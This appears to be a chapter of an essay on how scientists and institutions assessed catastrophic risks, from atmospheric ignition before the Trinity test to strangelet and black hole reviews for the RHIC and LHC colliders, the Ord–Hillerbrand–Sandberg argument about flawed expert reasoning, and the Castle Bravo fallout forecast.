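LA-602, the surviving study of atmospheric ignition, is dated August 14, 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so nobody can have relied on it when deciding to test the bomb. Popular accounts often get the timing wrong. *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*, for example, says Teller and Konopinski announced their findings six months before the test. The government kept the study secret until the 1970s (1979 according to Wiescher and Langanke, 1973 according to Nautilus).

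In the official history, David Hawkins wrote that "science and common sense" had assured that igniting the atmosphere was impossible. But this account was also written after the event, in 1946 and 1947, according to the title page of *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961).

Much less is known about what the physicists had written down before the test. Oppenheimer wrote a summary of the Berkeley discussions on August 20, 1942, and *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* cites it for its remarks on fusion fuel. Bethe remembered "one or two very good papers" by Konopinski and a colleague, but he may have been thinking of LA-602. There are also references to a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, which, if found, might show how much of the 1946 argument the physicists already had. There is good reason to think they did calculations before Trinity, but not to assume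 that those calculations had the same margin or pessimistic assumptions as LA-602.

In October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air. He added that the risk had been greater at the Trinity test, because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts." Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so it suited him to place the danger in the past. Even so, he had helped do the work behind those earlier conclusions and was describing it three months after the test.

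### Who had seen the argument

Bethe, Teller and Konopinski knew the argument that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere because they had made it. Oppenheimer accepted it after Bethe's calculation. According to Bethe, Fermi never believed there was a danger.

Compton was one of the few senior people in the project who could have checked the argument himself. He had studied how light scatters off electrons, and the extra energy loss described in LA-602 comes from the Compton effect. Yet Bethe said that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's "much better" ones, and that the danger was "still spooking in his mind" after the war. If Bethe remembered correctly, Compton had to trust his colleagues on a question in his own field because nobody sent him their work.

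James Conant, a chemist and president of Harvard who helped oversee the project, watched the test from ten miles away. *James B. Conant on Trinity (1945)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces the notes he wrote the next day. He had expected a quick flash, and when the light seemed to last for seconds, he first thought that the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility people had joked about a few minutes earlier. We can't infer from one moment of shock what he had believed the day before. He had clearly heard about the danger, but his notes don't show whether anyone had explained to him why it wasn't real.

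General Leslie Groves took command of the project in September 1942, after the Berkeley meeting. He certainly knew of the idea that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere by the time of the test. Slashdot quotes an oral history in which Groves recalls being annoyed when Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world.

The clearest evidence of why Groves wasn't worried comes from his testimony to a Senate committee, which the National Security Archive dates to November 28, 1945. Senator Richard Russell had read that exploding a large number of bombs might turn the Earth into a star. Groves's reply, reprinted by JF Ptak Science Books (2019), began with a joke that if it happened, nobody would be left to worry about it. He then deferred to his experts, saying that he had no views or knowledge of his own, but that "the best advisers tell me that they are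 not a bit worried." He was speaking four months after Trinity, about bigger bombs in the future, so his answer doesn't show which advisers he had asked before the test, or whether he had asked anyone.

There is even less evidence about what Groves's superiors knew. None of the accounts here cites a document in which anyone raised the question with Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, or with Presidents Roosevelt and Truman. They may have heard about it in conversation, or the scientists may have thought a danger they had ruled out wasn't worth a president's time.

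Hitler heard about a similar danger, according to the memoirs of his armaments minister, Albert Speer. Speer had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction, once started, would certainly stop, and Heisenberg gave no final answer. Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star. Germany failed to build a bomb for a different reason, which was that its scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war. Unlike Hitler, the elected leaders may never have heard about such a danger, on the surviving evidence, even after their experts had resolved the doubt.

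### Three in a million

Many people know the story through a number that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, in an article based on a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, in which Compton says he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Buck adds that the calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued.

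Horgan puts the chance at "slightly less" than one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. The radiation physicist H. C. Dudley used "three parts in a million" when he revived the story in 1975, which matches Buck, so Horgan's figure is probably a slip.

The number is hard to reconcile with the physics. Bethe's and Konopinski's work concerned how likely nuclei were to react and whether the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. LA-602 gives a ratio of two rates, and a ratio of 1.6 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of disaster. To get a probability, someone would have had to estimate how likely the physicists were to be wrong about the rates, and there is no sign that anyone did. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and answered Dudley with "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." That goes further than LA-602,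 which called it "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread.

Buck's article is poor evidence for the threshold, though she may not have invented it. Nautilus points out that many of her quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. In one of those quotations, Compton says it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. That sounds as if he would accept no risk at all, while a limit of three in a million allows some. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at that limit means an average of roughly 7,000 deaths, not counting everyone who would never have been born. A leader in a world war might have accepted that, but it would have been a decision to risk other people's lives, and there is no good evidence that Compton or anyone else made it in those terms.

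### What the later measurements showed

The worry returned with plans for underwater tests and larger bombs. Water is denser than air and contains more hydrogen, and hydrogen bombs would release up to a thousand times as much energy as Trinity. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and other nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, a young physicist who helped make the measurements and later directed the laboratory, said that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the data.

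Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 assumed. The overestimate was intentional and erred on the side of safety. At the temperatures the bombs produced, the nuclei also moved too slowly to overcome their repulsion often.

The secrecy kept Zucker's group from favoring the answer their superiors hoped for, even unconsciously, because they didn't know what it was. But they could check only the number they had orders to measure. If LA-602 had left out an important reaction or overestimated the radiation, they would have had no reason to look for the mistake.

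Thirty years after Trinity, Dudley's article led the government to have the calculation done again. Dudley was an outsider, his article had serious errors, and physicists were scornful, but the Department of Energy asked Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, the country's second nuclear weapons laboratory, to reassess the danger. Its director replied that even with extremely pessimistic assumptions, neither the air nor the sea could sustain the reaction.

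### Was it reasonable to go ahead?

Bethe, Teller and Oppenheimer had good reasons for their conclusion. Teller had every chance to defend his alarm and gave it up when Bethe found the flaw. The margin and pessimistic assumptions of LA-602 are harder to count in their favor, because they are documented only from 1946. If the wartime calculations were similar, the case for going ahead was strong. The experiments that Compton and Oppenheimer wanted in 1942, which nobody did before Trinity, would then matter less than they seem to, because the calculations would already have used a higher fusion rate than the experiments were likely to find.

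Groves could also have followed one argument without knowing any physics. If the Los Alamos scientists could not ignite deuterium, their best fuel, when they were trying to, they were unlikely to ignite the air by accident. Deuterium ignites much more easily than nitrogen because its nuclei have one unit of charge each instead of seven, so they repel each other far less. Bethe recalled that the group expected in 1942 that a bomb would ignite deuterium easily, but later found that this was very difficult.

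Ord is less impressed by how the project reached its conclusion. Because of wartime secrecy, nobody outside the project reviewed the calculations, so they got less scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper even though every life depended on them. The people checking them also wanted the bomb to go ahead. Ord doubts that they managed the risk successfully, partly because Los Alamos badly miscalculated the power of a hydrogen bomb in 1954. He suggests that the project could have asked one group to make the best case against testing and another to analyze the problem from scratch.

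That criticism is fair despite Bethe's role. He doubted the danger, but as far as the record shows, nobody had the job of questioning the reassurance just as skeptically. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, wrote to Bethe about the coming underwater tests. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but said that to an outsider the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak." Someone forwarded the letter to Groves, and five months later Konopinski, Marvin and Teller produced LA-602. The timing is consistent with the letter having prompted the report, but nobody has shown that it did.

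Secrecy and the war prevented the project from publishing its reasoning in 1945, but it could still have sought a second opinion from its own people. The race with Germany had ended when Germany surrendered in May, two months before the test, although the war with Japan continued. Compton had the necessary clearance, knew the relevant physics and was still worried, so the project could have sent him Konopinski's calculations and asked him to find a mistake.

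## Who judged whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth?

In 1999 physicists again had to say whether an experiment could destroy the world, this time in peacetime and in public. Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In July *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who feared that the machine might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek, a future Nobel Prize winner, replied that this wasn't credible. But he also mentioned strangelets, small lumps of a new form of matter, as "a speculative but quite respectable possibility," though he wrote that a strangelet disaster was not plausible. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Johnson (2009) thinks the mention set off the strangelet scare.

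Before the month was over, Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. They concluded that there was no reason to delay the machine.

### The strangelet

Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. A strangelet would also contain strange quarks, and some theorists think such matter could be more stable than ordinary matter. A positively charged strangelet would repel other nuclei and do no harm, but a negatively charged one would attract and absorb a nucleus, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and then repeat the process. In the worst case, it would turn the Earth into a ball about 100 meters in radius.

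*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised version of the committee's report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions that would all have to hold for strange matter to destroy the Earth. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small pieces of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do damage, those pieces would need a negative charge, and a collision would have to produce one. The committee thought all four unlikely, especially the last. Strangelets would be cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. A calculation that deliberately favored strangelet production gave one dangerous strangelet in about 10⁴⁶ collisions, and RHIC would produce only 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

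Physicists generally found these arguments convincing. But the arguments were theoretical and concerned conditions that no laboratory had yet produced, so the reviewers also looked for evidence in nature.

### What the Moon and the stars can rule out

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei, and they have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years. If these collisions made dangerous strangelets, a strangelet should have converted the Moon into strange matter by now, so the Moon's survival limits how often such collisions can make them.

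For iron nuclei hitting lunar iron at RHIC's energy, Jaffe and colleagues estimated about 2 × 10²² collisions over the Moon's life. They allowed for a strangelet being a million times less likely to survive there than at RHIC, which leaves 2 × 10¹⁶ useful trials. As the Moon is still there, the chance per collision is probably no higher than about one in 2 × 10¹⁶. For ten years of RHIC, then:

limit on the chance of disaster = (2 × 10¹¹) ÷ (2 × 10¹⁶) = 1 in 100,000.

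The main gap in the argument is whether a strangelet formed on the Moon would survive. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so anything produced keeps moving very fast and probably breaks up in the lunar soil. RHIC's beams meet head-on and their momentum cancels, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. If strangelets formed only at close to the speed of the collision's center of mass, none would survive on the Moon, and the Moon's existence would not be evidence that RHIC was safe.

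Three theorists at CERN, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), tried to close this gap in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, sometimes nearly head-on. Any slow strangelets this produced would drift into the gas from which stars form and later consume the stars, in explosions resembling supernovas. Astronomers see only a few supernovas per galaxy in a thousand years. From this rate, they calculated that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth in ten years of running was at most 2 in 100 million.

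That argument also has a gap, because stars take millions of years to form. A strangelet that decayed after a second would disappear harmlessly in space but would have time to come to rest on Long Island. Jaffe and colleagues considered this possibility highly contrived, but they conceded that under worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger, and they relied on the theory instead.

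In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000), a physicist at Cambridge and self-appointed devil's advocate, looked for further gaps in the committee's argument. He pointed out that even if the committee was right about everything else, the Moon's survival sets no useful limit on the risk if only collisions between gold nuclei make strangelets. Strangelets in space might also become harmless by reacting with hydrogen, while those on Earth would mostly meet heavier nuclei. He did not say that any of this was likely, but he argued that nobody can claim a limit of one in a million without being at least that confident in every assumption behind it.

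### Multiplying by six billion

In the first version of its report, the committee said that limits as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error." Dar and colleagues called their own limit of 2 in 100 million per decade safe and stringent, and said that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, showed that neither statement made sense. Over 500 million years, or 50 million decades, Dar and colleagues' limit adds up to 100 percent, so their calculation allowed for near-certain destruction within the period they called safe.

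Kent then multiplied each limit by the number of people alive, about six billion at the time:

expected deaths = chance of disaster × 6 billion.

| Evidence and assumption | Limit for ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron hitting iron at lower energies | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, very heavy nuclei hitting iron at lower energies | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
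| Moon, iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, very heavy nuclei hitting iron at RHIC's energy | no useful limit | no useful limit |
| Supernovas, very heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy | 2 in 100 million | 120 |

The figure of 120 deaths is an average. At that level of risk, almost certainly nobody would die, but there would be a very small chance that everybody would. Kent argued that the figure is still the right comparison, because societies usually treat one disaster that kills many people as at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths. The government would surely have refused permission for RHIC if the machine were certain to kill 120 members of the public, so on this view it should also have refused to accept a risk equal to that limit. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that multiplying the limit by the world's population was "absurd," but the calculation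 is the same as for the cracked bridge.

A better objection is that these figures are upper limits on the risk rather than estimates of it. Everything in both reviews is consistent with a true risk of zero, as Kent acknowledges. His method is fair when someone offers the limit alone as sufficient reassurance, as Dar and colleagues did, but it does much less to weaken the committee's final position, which rested on theory.

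Kent also compared the limits with British policy on radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted the yearly risk from certain unlikely events, each of which would typically kill about five people, to be below one in a million. The world's population was roughly a billion times larger than that death toll, so a consistent policy would require the risk of extinction to be about a billion times smaller, or 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The supernova limit, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, is two million times too high. Kent put the requirement at 10⁻²² a year if future generations count, but he was less sure of that figure because it depends on how many people would otherwise live and whether it is a loss if they never exist.

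Other physicists preferred a test that was easier to pass, in which an experiment is acceptable if it is less dangerous than asteroids. Kent put the yearly chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity at around one in a billion. He didn't see why that risk should excuse another that people could avoid. By comparison, he argued, an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not justify those deaths by saying that everyone dies eventually.

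Jaffe and colleagues thought the supernova calculation was far too cautious. If evidence from iron nuclei can stand in for evidence from gold, and if, as they expected, strangelets form more easily at lower energies, the upper limit on the risk falls to about 10⁻²¹ over the life of the machine. That would easily meet Kent's radiation standard, provided that strangelets last long enough to get into a star. Whether the evidence is good enough therefore depends on which assumptions are reasonable, and a layperson has to leave that judgment to physicists.

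The physicists had no special competence to decide how much risk to accept. After Kent's criticism, the committee withdrew the reassuring phrases and said it was not trying to determine what limit would be acceptable. Kent believed the government had approved RHIC partly because of the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked for approval again, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to that version.

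### The changing case for the Large Hadron Collider

Meanwhile, CERN was building a far more powerful machine near Geneva, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The main worry about the LHC was black holes, and the reasons for dismissing this worry changed repeatedly between 1999 and 2008. Most of what follows comes from Johnson, a critic of CERN's reviews.

In 1999 the Brookhaven committee calculated that gravity in RHIC's collisions was far too weak to form a black hole. It added that a collider powerful enough to be even remotely dangerous was "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. The calculation assumed that space has three dimensions. Two years later, two teams of theorists calculated that if space has extra, hidden dimensions, the LHC might produce black holes, perhaps one every second. The committee had therefore been overconfident about future machines, even though nobody had evidence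 that the extra dimensions exist or that the LHC would make black holes.

In 2003 a CERN panel accepted that black holes "will be produced" if the new theory is right. It concluded, reasonably, that they would be harmless because they would evaporate almost at once through a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974, though nobody had ever observed it. In 2004 the physicist William Unruh, whose work had helped to establish the theory behind this process, and a colleague exposed a weakness in the proof. They wrote that whether real black holes evaporate this way "remains an open question." When critics of the LHC seized on this, Unruh told the *New York Times* that they had missed his point, and that physics would have to be really weird for black holes not to evaporate.

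For the 2008 review, the theorists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano assumed that a black hole would not evaporate and asked what it would do. It would start out much smaller than an atom and rarely hit anything, so it would grow slowly. With several extra dimensions, it would take billions of years to threaten the Earth, but with only one, it might take as little as 300,000 years. They didn't find the shorter estimate reassuring enough, so they returned to the evidence from cosmic rays.

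The Earth's survival was not sufficient evidence of safety, for much the same reason that the Moon's wasn't. Black holes made by cosmic rays would move so fast that they might pass through the planet, while some made at the LHC could stay. Giddings and Mangano needed stars dense enough to stop a fast black hole, and they found eight white dwarfs, the compact remains of ordinary stars, with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. If the LHC could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays should have destroyed these stars long ago.

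Johnson sees a pattern of physicists quietly abandoning an argument when it weakens and defending the next one with equal conviction. But CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which reviewed the 2008 work, said the new argument added "further layers of safety" to the old ones. The committee has the stronger case on the physics, because by 2008 a disaster required extra dimensions, black holes that don't evaporate and some flaw in the argument from white dwarfs. But the changes can't show whether the assessors had open minds. Physicists who were right all along and kept facing new objections would leave much the same record as physicists who had made up their minds beforehand.

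The wording of the conclusions is more troubling, because the claims became stronger from one document to the next. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever." The CERN group that relied on their paper wrote of "no conceivable danger," and the policy committee wrote of "proof" that excluded any possibility of danger. The committee also cited the Sun as evidence, although Giddings and Mangano had found evidence from ordinary stars inadequate. A lawyer who had never studied physics spotted these differences by reading the documents side by side.

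In August 2008 the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected that the new argument left some risk. Under a different model of small black holes, he argued, one might give off energy equal to 12 megatons of TNT every second. He also suggested that black holes smaller than Giddings and Mangano had considered might slip through white dwarfs, and he proposed raising the collider's power gradually. Giddings and Mangano answered the first point within 19 days, saying that he had applied a formula inconsistently. They had not answered the second when Johnson wrote in 2009. The two physicists who had devised the model Plaga used later published a paper with a colleague arguing against any catastrophe. Their paper is good evidence for CERN's side on the first point, because they presumably understood the model better than anyone.

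### Who the assessors were

All five members of the 2008 safety group were from CERN's theory division. One of them, Mangano, had also co-written the paper the group relied on. Giddings worked in California, but in 2006 CERN had approved his application for a visiting position, which he took up in 2009. The 2003 panel was supposed to be independent, yet one of its six members was a CERN physicist. Even the CERN theorists who had vouched for RHIC in 1999 had a stake in the answer, since the LHC would also collide heavy nuclei and might raise the same questions about strangelets.

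The physicists who judged the risk had a good deal to lose. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a larger collider in Texas after spending $2 billion on it, and many physicists lost their jobs. Mangano told an audience at Oxford that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting" for a chance to close the laboratory.

Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, relies heavily on a remark by John Ellis, a senior CERN theorist who served on the 2008 group. Ellis told *Physics World* in 2010 that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion." He had just said that it is interesting to see why each new speculation poses no risk, and that the answer always comes back to cosmic rays. He also said that the community had a right to expect CERN to show that its safety arguments were valid. Without this context, the remark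 sounds like an admission that he had rigged the result.

In context, Ellis was saying that he already had an argument strong enough to answer any new worry. He was partly right, since the white-dwarf argument is also about cosmic rays. But the simple cosmic-ray argument had failed for slow black holes, and Giddings and Mangano needed months of work to find a version that held. Someone who expects every objection to fail may be a poor choice to look for one that succeeds, even if they are right each time.

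In a talk to colleagues shortly before the LHC started, Ellis also said that the best answer to critics was to get the machine working, because within weeks everyone would know that his group was right. This was bad reasoning, because a slowly growing black hole would have no noticeable effect for thousands of years. The Earth's survival would disprove only the faster scenarios. In one of these, the chaos theorist Otto Rössler calculated that the Earth might have little more than five years after the first collisions at full energy. The LHC reached 13 of its planned 14 trillion electronvolts in 2015, and the Earth has since survived longer than that.

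CERN had also stopped talking about probabilities. Its chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told the *New Yorker* that officials had instructions to say the chance of disaster was zero, rather than very small. After Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, put the risk at no more than one in 50 million, Ellis obtained a statement from him that he had never made an estimate. Rees's figure equals the old supernova limit for RHIC. An honest reason for avoiding numbers is that nobody knew how to calculate a meaningful one, as Bethe had said about igniting the atmosphere. But if experts give no number, a decision-maker can't weigh the risk against the benefit.

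In CERN's defense, it is hard to see who else could have done the calculations. By its own count, half the world's particle physicists work there at some point, and many of the rest know those who do. Outsiders made mistakes that specialists could see. When CERN asked Hermann Nicolai of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics to comment on Rössler's argument, he found it invalid and internally inconsistent. CERN also had five members of its policy committee, including the Nobel Prize winner Gerard 't Hooft, review its group's report, and professional societies in the United States and Britain endorsed the conclusion. The assessors faced the same risk as everyone else, and they had published their reasoning, which the Manhattan Project never did before Trinity.

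The reviewers were still not independent. The policy committee belonged to CERN, and Ellis said its members called the work "fantastic." Reviewers who want to survive can still miss a mistake. But ties to CERN didn't always stop people from criticizing. Kent, the sharpest critic of the risk figures, thanked CERN for financial support, and the Brookhaven committee thanked him for his help.

Particle physicists were probably the only people who could say how often a collision would make a black hole. A statistician could have caught the mistake about 500 million years, and astronomers outside CERN could have checked the eight white dwarfs. Deciding how much risk to accept was up to the governments that paid for the collider.

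### The lawsuits

In 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who had written the letter about RHIC, sued the US Department of Energy in Hawaii over the LHC. They argued that American law required the government to study the project's environmental impact before taking part. Judge Helen Gillmor took them seriously and wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists." But she ruled that the American share in the LHC was too small to give her court jurisdiction, and suggested that the argument belonged in the political process.

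Plaintiffs in Europe had no more success. A Swiss court dismissed a case because treaties give CERN immunity there. In Germany, a plaintiff tried to make the government use its CERN membership to stop the LHC from running at full power. The plaintiff lost and by early 2009 had appealed to the Federal Constitutional Court. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a temporary halt, in a short email that gave no reasons. When Johnson described the cases in 2009, none of these courts had ruled on whether the LHC was safe.

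RHIC was even harder to challenge. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, explains that the US government is immune from most lawsuits unless it has agreed to them. The law that lets people sue it for negligence excludes decisions left to an agency's discretion and only allows compensation afterwards, which would be useless if the Earth were destroyed. The Department of Energy therefore judged the risk of its own machine. By contrast, federal agencies that regulate private companies often step in when there is a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

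Judges sometimes stop an activity because of the harm it might do. In 1946 an American appeals court heard a case about a coal company that was removing the rock pillars supporting a mine near a railroad. The trial judge had heard equal numbers of experts on each side and let the work continue. The appeals court reversed that decision, saying that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds." Applied literally, that rule would also have stopped the trains, since running them put lives at some risk, but the case shows that a judge can act without knowing which experts are right.

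### What a judge could examine

Johnson proposes that judges examine the people who made the safety argument instead of trying to judge the physics. A judge would ask who employed the assessors, what they stood to lose, how their community treats dissent, how the argument had changed and how complicated it is. Career interests could not change an assessor's answer to simple arithmetic, but a long chain of reasoning offers many chances to choose a convenient assumption. By these standards, Johnson finds several reasons to be skeptical of CERN's assurances.

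He would also compare what scientists say about their own experiments with what they say about other people's risks. His main example is Lisa Randall, a particle physicist who called the danger from the LHC "essentially nonexistent." Writing about the financial crisis, she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and neglect unlikely events. She admitted she didn't quite know how to reconcile the two views. One possible answer is that cosmic rays have caused collisions like the LHC's for billions of years without destroying the Earth, while the mortgage market had no comparable track record. A judge could at least ask her to explain the difference and assess her answer.

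These are Goldman's questions about interests and track records, but a judge has more ways to answer them than a juror or a voter does, because a court can order people to hand over drafts and emails and make experts answer under oath. A court might have found out, for example, why the policy committee cited the Sun.

Almost any experiment at the edge of physics would fail Johnson's tests, whether or not it was dangerous, because the people who understand it will nearly always be the people who want it, and the safety argument will nearly always be complicated. A judge who stopped every experiment that failed the tests would stop nearly all research of this kind. Bias in the assessors is a reason to trust their assurance less, but it isn't evidence that a collider will do harm.

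It is a much better reason to order another review than to forbid the experiment. Kent wanted governments to agree on an acceptable risk beforehand and people with no stake in the project to join the debate well before the machine was ready. CERN left little time for either. Giddings and Mangano answered Plaga a little more than a week before the planned start. An electrical fault then wrecked part of the machine and delayed the first collisions by more than a year, which left time for another review.

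## How far should a very small probability in an expert report be believed?

When experts do put a number on the chance of a catastrophe, it is often around one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that readers are naive to take such a number at face value, because it is the chance of catastrophe if the experts' argument is sound, and the experts may have made a mistake.

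### One in a billion becomes one in a million

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen in two ways: either the argument is sound and the unlikely event happens anyway, or the argument is unsound and the event happens. The two exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of the second multiplied by the chance of the first given the second. Writing "given" as a vertical bar,

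P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The experts supply only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. The reader has to estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely the catastrophe would be in that case.

In Ord and colleagues' example, the experts report a chance of one in a billion. Their argument looks very solid, so the reader puts the chance of a flaw at only one in 1,000. Even with a flaw, the catastrophe seems unlikely, and the reader puts that at one in 1,000 too. Then

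P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001001.

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the experts refined their analysis and reported one in a trillion instead, the total would fall by only about 0.1 percent. To lower it substantially, they would have to reduce the chance that their analysis contains a mistake.

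The rule for the cracked bridge was that the benefit must exceed the probability of harm times the loss. The probability in that rule should be P(X), not P(X | A). If a billion lives are at stake, the reported probability gives one expected death and the corrected one gives about 1,000. The correction hardly matters for everyday risks, such as an additional one-in-a-million chance of a house fire.

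### How often experts get it wrong

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer uses a theory of gravity. She builds a model from it by deciding which planets to include and entering the measured positions and speeds. Then she calculates. The theory and the model don't have to be perfectly correct, only accurate enough for the purpose. If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct, then

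P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

To take invented figures, the theory behind an expert's argument might have a 99.9 percent chance of being sound, the model 99 percent and the calculations 99.9 percent. The argument would then have about a 1.2 percent chance of being flawed, assuming that arithmetic errors are no more likely when the theory or the model is bad.

Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's cooling that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was wrong because his theory left out radioactive decay, which heats the rock and had not yet been discovered. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

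Nobody has reliable statistics on how often risk assessments contain serious mistakes, so Ord and colleagues use substitutes, such as the rate at which journals retract papers. A 2007 study of biomedical research found about six retractions per 100,000 papers, but estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Most retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest errors. These figures are old, and retraction rates depend on how closely people check papers as well as on how many mistakes the papers contain.

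Ord and colleagues base their estimate of arithmetic errors on hospitals, where staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, so Ord and colleagues suggest a rate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, which found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results, and audits of working spreadsheets, which found error rates of around 88 percent.

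These figures are good evidence that careful people make mistakes, but they don't measure the probabilities in the formula. If a reader counts every slip as a flaw, P(not A) will be high, but P(X | not A) must then be low, because most wrong digits in a spreadsheet don't turn a safe project into a dangerous one. It would be inconsistent to take the first number from spreadsheet audits and the second from disasters.

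The number of steps in an argument may be a better guide. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument that CERN's theorists made for the Brookhaven collider. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of containing an error, which is far larger than the risk it was supposed to put an upper limit on.

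### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues' main example of a bad model comes from Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the designers predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. The usual explanation, which Ord and colleagues repeat, is that the designers overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, the more common of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel. A fast neutron hitting lithium-7 can produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily.

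Bates and Chadwick (2024) call this explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. Their laboratory, Los Alamos, recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes and found that lithium-7 had added little to it. Livermore ran its own codes and got similar results. Physicists did know little about the lithium-7 reaction before the test, and their estimate of how readily it produces tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original calculations, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

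A wrong explanation circulated for decades, even inside Los Alamos, and was repeated in a paper about experts' undetected mistakes. The example still shows that experts make such mistakes, because the prediction was off by a factor of about two whatever the cause. But nobody can now say with confidence whether the error was in the model or the calculation.

The size of the explosion wasn't what put the islanders in danger. Kunkle and Ristvet's official history, *Castle Bravo: Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (2013), reports that on February 18 the designers had sent the test's scientific leaders an upper limit of 15 megatons, which they described as a yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations." (The Nuclear Weapon Archive, which Ord and colleagues cite, gives an estimated maximum of 8 megatons.) William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, kept aircraft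 far enough away to allow for an even larger explosion, which may have saved their crews.

The serious mistake was in the fallout forecast. Most of the radioactive debris from a 1952 hydrogen bomb test had seemed to vanish into the upper atmosphere. The forecasters for Bravo paid too little attention to debris from the stratosphere, where fine volcanic dust can stay for months. But Bravo exploded on a coral reef, and the larger pieces of pulverized reef soon fell back to earth. In the reconstruction that Kunkle and Ristvet consider the best, about 90 percent of the fallout came from the stratospheric part of the cloud. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, and a Japanese fisherman whose boat was in the area died.

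Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the inhabited atolls would have been contaminated even if the explosion had been as small as planned. A later test of 7 megatons made a cloud of nearly the same size.

At the midnight briefing before the test, the forecasters made the most pessimistic assumption they could about the wind at 10,000 feet, and still concluded that no fallout should reach Rongelap and Rongerik, the two closest of the contaminated atolls. But that wind turned out to have almost nothing to do with what happened. The pessimistic assumptions about fusion in LA-602, the study of atmospheric ignition, were similarly limited, because they could only guard against errors about fusion.

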